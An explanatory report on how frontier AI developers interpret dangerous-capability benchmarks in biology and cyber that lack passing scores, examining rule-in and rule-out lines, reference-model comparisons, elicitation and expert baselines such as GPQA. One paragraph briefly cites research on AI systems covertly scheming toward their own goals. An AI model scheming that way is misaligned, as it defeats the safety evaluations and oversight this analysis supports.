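# Reporting AI capability results when a benchmark has no passing score

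## What a passing score is for, and why some benchmarks have none

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks or questions on which a model receives a score. Each company's safety policy describes in words the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. To judge from a score whether a model has reached a threshold, someone has to choose a cutoff score and argue that a model below it lacks the ability in question.

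Several benchmarks, mostly in biology and AI research, have no passing score, or none that outsiders can see. Companies still publish their models' scores on them, usually in a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that accompanies a new model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require safety policies of this kind, but that companies' reliance on internal tests makes it hard for third parties to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

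### From a harm to a number

A benchmark's passing score, or threshold, is derived step by step from a possible harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from computer security, in which an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official needs a threat model, which is an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Here the threat is from insiders, developers who already work at the sites. They can already program and know the site, so the test leaves out those skills. The remaining critical skill is moving from one machine to the next inside the network, and the threshold is doing so with a high probability of avoiding detection by standard security software.

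Someone had to make a choice at every step. An official worried about outsiders would also have wanted to test reconnaissance, and another might have objected to "high probability".

In biology the choices are wider, including how much harm to count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages in which OpenAI's policy reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. SB-53 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people or one billion dollars.

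Some thresholds are stated in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines CB-1, the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with a potential for catastrophic damage. Applying this threshold requires deciding how much help is significant, and compared with what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 made the comparison with the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's nearest equivalent uses those available in 2021. By July 2026, Anthropic had conceded that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1.

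The step from words to a benchmark is probably the longest. Anterola and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. They find that existing tests concentrate on planning and on part of the third stage, enhancing an agent. The field has no agreed AI evaluations for formulation and delivery, where the consequences are potentially greatest. Choosing a benchmark therefore means choosing one part of the path to represent the whole. Anthropic's policy used to name in advance the evaluations whose results would indicate that a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.2, of April 2026, no longer does this and instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model brings no significant increase in the likelihood of catastrophe.

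The last element is the passing score itself. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that it sets beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Gekker and colleagues say that any threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, that someone should be able to justify why reaching it makes the threat more likely, and that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model is over it. They want disagreements about the threshold to surface while the test is being designed, because a dispute over finished results would come just when someone has to make a decision.

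### A benchmark with two lines

Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks, each about a different biological agent, have both kinds of threshold that developers use. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science. In each task, the model uses software tools to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it gets every subtask right.

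Anthropic sets a rule-out line at 50% and a rule-in line at 80%. If a model scores below 50%, the company concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability. If the model scores above 80%, the company concludes that it has the capability, or treats it as if it does. A score in between calls for more evaluation.

| Model | Task 1 (best of five attempts) | Task 2 (success in any of five attempts) | Zone |
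|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.635 | Middle on both |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.83 | 0.720 | Above rule-in on task 1, middle on task 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | Above rule-in on both |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 | Above rule-in on both |

Anthropic published the first two rows in May 2025. It wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". Both of its scores were below that threshold but above the rule-out line, so these tasks alone were not enough to clear the model. Anthropic released it under its ordinary safeguards based on other evidence, including sessions in which biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned the model and found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. Opus 4 had one score above the rule-in line and one below it. Anthropic said it could not rule the capability out and applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, without declaring the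 threshold crossed.

In November 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic spelled out how little the lines decide by themselves. A model that passes a rule-out line has not thereby met the capability threshold; the test has merely stopped being useful for ruling the capability out. Passing a rule-in line doesn't settle the question either, since the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the totality of the evidence. By then the scores on both tasks were above 80%. (Anthropic described the Opus 4.5 scores as exceeding those of Sonnet 4.5, though on task 1 the newer model scored lower.)

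The counting method matters as much as the lines. If a model completes a task in 13% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is about 50%. At 28% per attempt, the chance is about 81%. A reader who mistook the lines on task 2 for single-attempt success rates would think they require a far more reliable model than they do.

### Why a low score can prove more than a high one

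Developers mostly use benchmarks to argue that a model can't do something. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that Google DeepMind maps each capability threshold to a measurable score, and that a model scoring below it needs no special mitigations because it lacks the capabilities misuse would require.

The logic depends on the skill being necessary for the harm. If an attack has six steps and fails unless all of them work, the chance of success is a product,

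P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆,

where each p is the chance of getting through one step after completing the earlier ones. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. If a novice has a 1% chance at some step and the model can't help there, perfect help everywhere else still leaves the total at or below 1%. Now suppose that the model excels at a different step and lifts the novice's chance there from 50% to 100%. The total doubles, which is not nothing, but it may double from one in a million to two in a million. So a low score on a necessary skill is evidence that the model can't carry an unskilled person through, while a high score shows that it meets one requirement among several.

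Anterola and colleagues build this into a trigger that they sketch for biology. Expert-level scores on tests of virology and laboratory protocols are only a precondition. The trigger would also need evidence of a significant gain at the stages where the barriers are physical or depend on hands-on skill. They also advise caution about low scores, because some steps can be done by several routes, and a model that fails on the route in the benchmark may still help with another. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). They also think the physical barriers are weakening as laboratory automation and biological design software improve.

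In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set out the assumptions behind any argument from low scores. The paper is about AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, but they present the assumptions as common to all arguments from inability. The threat model must include every capability that matters. The tasks must cover those capabilities, or failure on the existing tasks must predict failure on the missing ones. The tasks must be realistic enough that the results carry over to actual use. The testers must have brought out close to the model's best performance. Balesni and colleagues consider none of these easy to verify.

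That last assumption concerns elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A model may score low because it refused the questions or lacked a search tool, and a more determined user could then get much better results from it. Such a score measures the testers' effort, so they can't use it to rule anything out.

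Anthropic's virology testing is an example of this work. The 2025 figures for task 2 are the highest scores from several versions of each model, and where Sonnet 4 refused part of the task, the testers substituted a version without the safety training. Poor elicitation matters less when the score is high, because a model that reaches 0.83 with mediocre prompting can score at least that well with better prompting.

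### Four ways to lack a line

Sometimes a benchmark has no passing score because nobody can map its scores to harm. The mapping is easier in computer security, where testers can watch a model attempt an entire 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and records of real intrusions give some idea of the damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose using any complete run of the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget as a common trigger. They offer no working trigger for biology. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so nobody can check an estimate of risk against outcomes. None of the seven candidate measures they examined was at once unsaturated, validated across the field and broad enough to cover the full path to an attack.

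More elaborate scoring does not close this gap. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, multiplies the share of harmful requests a model complies with by the severity of the resulting output. *FUSE* states that this product, measured in rubric points per query, is not a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

A benchmark may also lack a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same or matched tasks. Without one, a score of 45% could be worse than a student's or better than any specialist's. SecureBio's creative biology questions had neither a baseline nor an obvious passing score when Anthropic reported on them in May 2025.

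A threshold that once worked can stop being useful when a benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or can no longer rule anything out. The second can happen long before the first. One of Anthropic's programming tests, which asks for an efficient way to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, had a rule-out threshold of success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, about a third. Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out, even though later models had plenty of room to improve on that score.

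A developer may also have a passing score but keep it private. Anthropic says that some of its thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are sensitive, and that it shares the complete assessment only with its outside testing partners. There is a good case for this, since a detailed account of where a model succeeds could help someone misuse it. But it leaves general readers without a passing score to compare results against.

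When a benchmark has no usable passing score, developers often compare the new model with a reference model, an earlier one they have already judged acceptable, to see whether the new one scores higher. In July 2026, Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison to conclude that Claude Opus 5 did not cross CB-2, its upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Opus 5 scored about as well as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic cited further evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. An argument based on a reference model can be no sounder than the original judgment of that model.

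### What an outside reader needs

To weigh any such result, an outsider needs to know four things: what the company measured, including the elicitation and how it counted attempts; what it compared the score with; what it concluded; and what result would have changed that conclusion. For the virology tasks of May 2025, the first three are largely public, but the fourth is public only for low scores. A score under 50% would have let Anthropic count the task as evidence that the model lacked the capability. Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed when Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, which was over the rule-in line, and readers cannot work out from the two published lines what score would have led it to do so.

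## The creative biology questions: comparing a score with earlier models

Anthropic's reporting on SecureBio's "creative biology" questions is probably the clearest published case of a developer giving a score while admitting that it does not know what a passing score would be. The company said so in four system cards between May 2025 and February 2026, while its models' scores rose from about 0.4 to 0.6. To interpret the scores, it compared each new model with earlier ones.

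### Harmless questions about a dangerous skill

The questions test the unusual knowledge a biologist would need to engineer harmless biological agents in creative ways. Anthropic used them as a weak proxy for the development of novel biological weapons. Questions about real weapons would have created an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could do harm simply by existing or becoming public. Anyone who obtained the test would have had a list of harmful ideas and the correct answers.

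The safer test requires the extra assumption that a model's skill with harmless agents is evidence of its skill with dangerous ones. Anthropic gave no measure of how closely the two are related, and its wording changed over time. In September 2025 it called the questions weak proxies of "knowledge involved in this process", a more modest claim, but by November it had gone back to referring to novel bioweapons development.

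The questions were one of three tests that Anthropic ran in May 2025 for its upper threshold on such weapons. Later cards call this threshold CBRN-4, and a model crosses it by giving substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance with designing a new weapon. The other two were a set of computational biology tasks and a series of conversations in which an expert probed the model for help with weapon design.

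Anthropic expected a model that did poorly on the questions to be unable to help with creative weapons work, so a low score would have been informative. But no recent model had a low score. SecureBio's own researchers expected human experts to get about 10%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, had scored 41%, which is hard to call poor under any definition. Anthropic therefore couldn't use the test for the easiest inference, that a model lacked this ability, and had to find another use for it.

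### On par with Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic wrote under the heading "Threshold" that the test had no clear threshold, but that a result "on par with Claude Sonnet 3.7" would count as "weak evidence of rule-out". Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 under its ordinary safeguards, so if a new model was no better at creative biology, the danger from this skill had presumably not grown. The company said it would not use the result as a strong rule-out.

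Claude Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45 ± 0.08, compared with 0.41 ± 0.1 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.37 ± 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged the scores comparable and took them as weak evidence against a strong increase in capability. In its summary of the biology results, it cited the comparison as one reason to think Opus 4 was still far from the upper threshold.

Anthropic does not define the ± it reports with these scores. If graders marked each answer right or wrong, the ± can't be the spread of scores from question to question. Anthropic gave Opus 4 thirty attempts at each question, and it scored 0.81 when only the best attempt counted, so it never found the right answer on 19% of the questions. With that many zeros, a mean of 0.45 implies a standard deviation across questions of at least about 0.22.

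That leaves two likely readings. The ± may be a standard error, or it may be a 95% margin of error, which is about two standard errors wide. In another part of the same card, on how often the models refuse harmful requests, Anthropic treats its ± figures as margins of error, but nothing ties the biology figures to that convention. The difference matters for what came later. If ± 0.1 is a margin of error, Sonnet 3.7's score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.51. If it is a standard error, the range is roughly 0.21 to 0.61, which is wide enough to include the score of every later model. (Comparing two models question by question would give a sharper answer, but Anthropic published only the averages.)

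### Small steps from a moving reference

| Model | Reported | Mean score | Above or below Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | May 2025 | 0.41 ± 0.1 | – | Reference model |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | −0.04 | "generally comparable to earlier models" |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | +0.04 | "generally comparable to earlier models" |
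| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 0.488 ± 0.09 | +0.08 | Used as the comparison for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.488 ± 0.08 | +0.08 | "performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.1" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.524 | +0.11 | "a slight increase" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.603 | +0.19 | "a substantial increase" |

Anthropic reported both September scores as 0.48, and the third decimal place comes from the November card. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed the "substantial increase" to Opus 4.5, evidently a mistake for Opus 4.6.

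The main weakness of comparing each model with earlier ones is that gradual changes could hide the point at which a model crosses an important threshold. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" from the start, in May 2025, and gave it as the reason for not treating the test as a strong rule-out. It repeated the warning in all three later cards.

Comparing every new model with a fixed reference, such as Sonnet 3.7, helps reveal small gains that add up across releases. But in September 2025 Anthropic changed the rule so that a model provided weak evidence of rule-out if it was on par with "previous Claude models". If each model can score higher than the last by some tolerance d and still count as on par, then after k releases the newest model can score k × d above the first while every release satisfies the rule.

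Anthropic never said how close counts as "on par", so the tolerance here is 0.08, the ± on most of its published scores. From Sonnet 3.7 through the successive Opus models, the steps in score are 0.04, 0.038, 0.036 and 0.079. All four are within the tolerance, including the last, which Anthropic called substantial. When each model is compared with Sonnet 3.7 instead, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are only just within the tolerance, Opus 4.5 is outside it, and Opus 4.6 differs by more than twice the tolerance.

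On this reading, the May 2025 rule would have stopped giving even weak evidence of rule-out in November 2025. Anthropic reported "a slight increase" that month, which fairly described a rise of 0.036 over the previous models. By February, the score was nearly 50% higher than Sonnet 3.7's, and the share of marks missed had fallen by a third, from 59% to 40%. In its written results, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 only with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

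So the warning about gradual change was justified, but nobody knows what score on this test would indicate a dangerous level of capability, so we can't tell whether models have reached it. Anthropic noticed the last increase, but by then no rule attached any consequence to it, because the sentence about weak evidence of rule-out had disappeared from the cards in November.

Part of the rise may come from a change in which scores Anthropic reported. In May 2025 Anthropic reported results for the final, released model unless it stated otherwise. By November it was reporting the highest score that any of several versions of the model had reached during training. The best of several noisy scores is usually higher than a typical one. With four equally good versions and a standard deviation of 0.03 from run to run, the best score would on average be about 0.03 too high, which is most of the "slight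 increase". The actual variation is not public, so these figures are only an illustration. The change in reporting can't explain the larger step to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic used the same method for both models.

Opus 4.5 made only a slight advance on the benchmark, which makes one expert's assessment of it puzzling. In November 2025, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days and told Anthropic that, unlike previous models, it could produce some creative ideas that were credible for enhanced biological threats. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign.

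Three months later the score rose by twice as much, but the evidence from people using the model hardly changed. Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which compares people working with a model against people working without it. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups that used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5.

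A comparison of groups this small could easily miss a real difference, and one expert's impression over two days is also limited evidence. Still, the benchmark results and the human evidence differ on which release was the bigger step. That casts some doubt on Anthropic's more modest use of the questions, as a weak signal of whether models are getting substantially better.

### A human score under the heading "Threshold"

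In May and September 2025, Anthropic named two obstacles to interpreting the test. It didn't know how to map a score to the threat, and it had no human baseline, though one was in development. By November it had at least a preliminary baseline and no longer listed the second obstacle. The "Threshold" entry now gave biology PhDs' score of 14% on a subset of the questions instead of a comparison with earlier models. The February card has the same entry.

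SecureBio's guess of about 10% had been a good one, but the new figure can't serve the purpose its heading suggests. It can't be used to rule out the dangerous capability, because every model in the series had already passed it, with the weakest, Sonnet 4, scoring more than two and a half times as much. Anthropic did not use it to rule the capability in either, or it would have had to conclude that models as far back as Sonnet 3.7 had the dangerous capability.

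Anthropic explained in February 2026 that the threshold for an individual test usually shows performance relative to a reference person, or some notable absolute measure, and that it serves as a reference point. This makes the 14% easier to understand. Readers can see from it that the questions are hard for trained people and that a score of 0.5 is therefore impressive rather than mediocre, which they could not have known from the model scores alone.

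Although the phrase "on par with Claude Sonnet 3.7" was vague, it let readers know what Anthropic would conclude from a given result. Anthropic attached no such conclusion to the 14% that replaced it. A reader who goes by the heading might think that Opus 4.6 had exceeded a danger line by a factor of four, but Anthropic did not infer this.

The figure is hard to use even as a description. Anthropic did not report how many PhDs took part, what their specialities were, or how long they had. It also did not give the models' scores on the subset of questions that the PhDs answered, so if those questions were easier or harder than the rest, the comparison is off by an unknown amount. Anthropic avoided this problem in the same November card on a separate bioinformatics test, which also had a human baseline for only some of the tasks. It gave Opus 4.5's score both on the full set (0.737) and on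 the tasks that people had done (0.732).

The gap between 14% and 60% is wide enough that it would probably remain with better measurement. But a more exact human score would still not show what score on harmless questions would indicate that a model is useful to a weapons programme.

### The mean or the best of thirty

All the scores in the table are averages. Anthropic asked the models each question repeatedly, and their answers varied widely between attempts. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raises Opus 4's score from 0.45 to 0.81 and Sonnet 4's from 0.37 to 0.74. Switching from the average to the best attempt therefore changes these scores by more than the entire rise in average score from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6.

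Anthropic considers the mean more faithful because the questions are hard to verify. An adversary with 30 answers would not know which was correct, so they could not take advantage of the best one.

There is also a statistical reason to use the mean. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A best-of-30 score near 0.8 could therefore come from a knowledgeable model with uneven performance, or from one that guesses widely and is nearly always wrong.

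Anthropic's reason applies to the wrong adversary. The novices in the lower threshold typically can't check answers, but the creative biology questions belonged to the upper threshold, which is about state programmes. These can be expected to have laboratories and trained biologists, who can look up claims, throw out answers that make no sense and test some of what is left. Even imperfect checking helps. If the model gets a question right 45% of the time, an expert who rejects half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones is left with answers that are right 62% of the time (0.45 ÷ 0.725).

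For a programme of this kind, the relevant score is between the mean and the best of 30, depending on how well its staff can tell good answers from bad. Testing ideas in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so the relevant score may be well short of 0.81. But using the mean assumes that staff can't tell good answers from bad at all. On the long-form virology tasks in the same card, Anthropic was less strict and counted the best of five attempts.

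It is sensible to publish both the mean and the best-of-30 score, as Anthropic did in May and September 2025. In September, it reported a best-of-30 score of 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, slightly below Opus 4's 0.81, but a slightly higher mean. If these differences are more than noise, Sonnet 4.5 was answering much the same questions more reliably, without being able to answer new ones. From November onward, Anthropic's written results included neither the best-of-30 score nor the ±. Readers therefore can't tell whether Opus 4.6 reached 0.603 by becoming more consistent or by solving problems that no earlier model had solved, a distinction that matters in a test of creativity.

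### Expert judgment instead of the questions

The series ends with Opus 4.6. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, was Anthropic's first under a rewritten safety policy. In it, Anthropic confirmed that it had omitted the creative biology questions because they had been superseded by its red teaming, in which experts question a model at length to find out how much dangerous help it can give. Anthropic added that the questions had played "only a very limited role" in assessing earlier models.

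That account is fair to the more recent cards. In September 2025 Anthropic based its case against the upper threshold on the computational biology tasks. In February 2026 it described its automated benchmarks for that threshold as largely saturated and relied mainly on uplift trials and red teaming. The account is a little less fair to the May 2025 card, where the creative biology result was weak evidence but still part of the stated argument.

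The omission was unfortunate because Mythos Preview's score might have shown the largest step of the series. Anthropic described the model as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, and the questions still left room for improvement, since Opus 4.6 was missing 40% of the marks. In the same card, Anthropic kept reporting a set of AI research tasks that its models had outgrown, to allow comparison with earlier models. It could have done the same here, with a note that the score did not affect the decision.

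Readers instead got a measure that is closer to the actual danger. More than a dozen specialists worked with Mythos Preview on scenarios for high-casualty weapons and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offers rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also published a cutoff for these ratings, which it never did for the creative biology questions. If at least a third of the experts, and at least three, gave a 4, Anthropic would take this as a meaningful signal that the model might plausibly have reached CB-2, the upper threshold under the new policy. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

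A reader can now see what result would have worried the company, but Anthropic did not explain why it set the line at a third of the experts, and the ratings depend on who is on the panel. The scale is also so coarse that a model could improve considerably while the median stays at 2, which could bring back the frog-boiling problem.

The written findings don't show gradual change any better. Anthropic summed up the experts' view of Mythos Preview in almost the same words it had used for Opus 4.6: a useful force multiplier for the speed and breadth of research, but not consistently capable of genuinely novel or creative insights. The only direct comparison comes from experts who had tested both models. They noted improvements in tool use and chemistry, and two of them raised their feasibility scores for the same scenario.

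## "PhD-level" scores: what an expert baseline measures

SecureBio gave some of its creative biology questions to biology PhDs, and their score of 14% showed that the questions were hard. When a test has no passing score, developers often explain a result by comparing it with experts' results, and they tend to shorten the comparison to "PhD-level". The phrase gives the experts' qualification but leaves out which PhDs took the test, how long they worked, what tools they had, and how their answers were turned into a single number.

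Many "PhD-level" claims rest on one test, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They took unusual care over the human scores, so GPQA is a good example for examining what such scores measure.

### How specialists wrote and checked GPQA

GPQA consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists who held a PhD or were working towards one. A second specialist in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Three "non-experts", highly skilled people trained in another field, then tried it with free use of the web. Rein's team paid almost $100 an hour on average and offered the non-experts large bonuses for correct answers. The dataset cost about $120,000.

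The specialists who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The non-experts reached 34% after spending more than half an hour per question on average, according to the summary of GPQA in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Blind guessing would give 25%. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so 34% corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers and 65% to about 53%. GPQA has "Google-proof" in its name because non-experts still scored far below specialists after half an hour of searching.

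The 65% reflects the quality of the questions as well as the specialists' skill, because a specialist can also miss a question that is badly written or has the wrong answer marked as correct. In a quarter of the cases where specialists disagreed with the question's writer, they later explained their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35). The 74% is therefore mainly a measure of the questions, since it estimates how many have an answer that specialists accept.

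Both figures cover every question that Rein's team collected, before any filtering. Later writers have applied the 65% to other sets. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives it for the main benchmark of 448 questions, and *All evaluations*, a page on the independent model-testing site Artificial Analysis, gives it for the hardest 198.

### Why the original specialists can't be the baseline for Diamond

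Those 198 questions make up GPQA Diamond, the version that companies usually report. A question qualified if most of the non-experts got it wrong and both checking specialists got it right. It could also qualify if only one specialist got it right, provided the other had made a clear mistake.

The rule is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it makes the checkers' scores on Diamond useless as a baseline, because it keeps only questions that at least one of the two checkers answered correctly. If only one checker was right on a share f of the questions, their average accuracy on Diamond is 1 − f/2, regardless of how much they know.

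To see the size of the distortion, suppose that every specialist has a 65% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others. Two specialists will both be right on 42% of the questions. If we keep only those questions, the two score 100%, while a new specialist would still average 65%. The rule lowers non-experts' scores. Three people who each have a 34% chance, judged only on questions that at least two of them missed, would score about 20%, which is worse than guessing.

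Valid questions differ in difficulty, and Diamond excludes most of the faulty questions, so new specialists should score somewhat higher on it than on the full pool. Measuring how much higher would require testing new specialists.

### The PhDs that OpenAI recruited

OpenAI did that for the launch of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass the experts with PhDs whom the company had recruited to answer the Diamond questions. o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question, and 78.0% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

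o1's lead of about eight points over these particular PhDs is probably real. With 198 questions, the standard error on o1's score is about three points (√(0.773 × 0.227 ÷ 198)). The PhDs' score is harder to assess because the announcement does not state how many took part, what OpenAI paid them, how long they had, or whether they could search the web.

It also does not state whether physicists answered only physics questions. Suppose that specialists get 80% in their own field and, like the GPQA non-experts, 34% outside it. They would average 70% if about a fifth of their questions came from outside their fields. So a score of 70% could come from people who were well matched to the questions but found them hard, or from stronger people who answered some questions outside their fields.

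The average also hides large differences between subjects. o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Physics raised the average, but in biology and chemistry, the subjects closest to biological and chemical weapons, o1 did no better than the PhDs' overall score. The announcement doesn't give the PhDs' scores by subject, so we can't tell from it whether o1 beat the biologists at biology.

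OpenAI qualified the claim right after making it, warning readers not to conclude that o1 is "more capable than a PhD in all respects". It said the model had only done better on some of the problems that someone with a PhD should be able to solve, which is a fair description of the evidence. But the post's opening summary, the part that people repeat, includes the phrase "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" without the qualification.

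Outsiders can check the model's score in such a comparison, but nobody outside OpenAI can retest the PhDs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs its own tests of models on Diamond and compares the results with those that developers report.

### What a score of 96% supports

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 96% on Diamond for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of independent results, lists three other models between 94.7% and 95.5%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated.

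On 198 questions, a score of 96% means about eight answers were marked wrong. Some of those eight questions may be faulty, since two specialists can agree with the question writer's wrong answer if they share the writer's mistake. Once a model gets every sound question right, it can improve its score only by better predicting question writers' mistakes.

The 96% score shows that Astra picks the right answer to nearly all of a fixed set of hard science questions, far more often than the PhDs OpenAI tested in 2024. It also correctly answers questions that skilled outsiders with a search engine mostly got wrong.

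A high Diamond score doesn't show that a model beats specialists as a group. Every Diamond question is there because at least one of the specialists who checked it answered correctly, so the specialists would score 100% if we counted the better of their answers on each question. The test also leaves out most of what people learn during a PhD, such as choosing a problem, getting an experiment to work, or noticing that a result can't be right. For a company deciding on safeguards, a high score is evidence of broad scientific knowledge, but it isn't evidence about the stages of an attack that depend on physical materials and hands-on skill.

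### Ten experts and three expert levels

Whether the baseline is the average expert's score or the number of questions that at least one expert gets right makes a large difference, even when nobody selects the questions. Suppose ten experts answer the same ten questions and get 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 of them right, and there is only one question that all ten get wrong. The average score is four, but at least one expert gets each of the other nine questions right. A model that gets six right is above the first baseline and below the second.

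| Way of reporting the experts | "Expert level" | The model's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 40% | Well above expert level |
| Best single expert | 70% | Below expert level |
| At least one expert correct | 90% | Far below expert level |

All three rows accurately summarise the same answer sheets. The median is also 40%. The average is the score to expect from one of these people chosen at random. The bottom row is the score the ten could reach as a team if they always recognised the right answer when one of them proposed it, which real teams often fail to do.

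The best single expert's score is partly luck, which matters if that score is used to define "expert level". If ten equally good people each had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly on a ten-question test, the top score would still average between six and seven. The top score also rises with the number of people tested, so a developer that recruits more experts sets a higher bar for its own model.

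*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. At least two experts try each task. If attempt quality is normally distributed, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. Beating this baseline is therefore harder than beating the average attempt, and harder still on tasks that more experts tried.

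The expert baseline can also shift when people skip questions. Someone who tries five of ten questions and gets four right has scored 80% or 40%, depending on whether blanks count as wrong. Leaving out blanks is reasonable if experts skip questions outside their field, but a model that has to answer everything is then compared with people who chose their questions.

### Who takes the test, and how hard they try

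The choice of whom to test matters most. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this choice. Experts with plenty of time and web access can stand for the upper limit of human ability, while novices with little time are closer to ordinary users who have no AI system. The right comparison depends on the threat model. A developer worried that a model could replace a specialist adviser should compare it with specialists, but one worried that it could help a novice get further needs to know how far novices get without it.

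Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise agreeing on the type of baseline in detail with the people who will use the results, and working out whether those users would be concerned if a model beat it. This is probably the most useful step a developer can take when a test has no passing score, because it establishes what beating the baseline would mean before anyone sees the result.

Paying participants can make a human baseline worse as well as better. AISI tried paying people a base rate for each answer plus a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some of them typed a short wrong answer and moved on. This lowers the human score and makes the model look better by comparison. AISI now asks colleagues to look for ways to cheat a payment scheme before it runs a large experiment.

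Two studies from 2026 show how much the conditions can differ. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 online workers £15 an hour to answer an average of 18 items each, which took them about 53 minutes. They spent about three minutes per item, a tenth of the time the GPQA non-experts spent. They could use the web and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. These conditions may suit a study of how people and AI work together, but a model that outscored these workers would have beaten people who spent little time on each item, some of whom may have had another model's help.

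*TasteVal* is near the other extreme. Its 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before they saw the task. They all worked within the same limits on time and computing and used the same AI model to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This matching is meant to make judgment about experiments the main source of differences between results.

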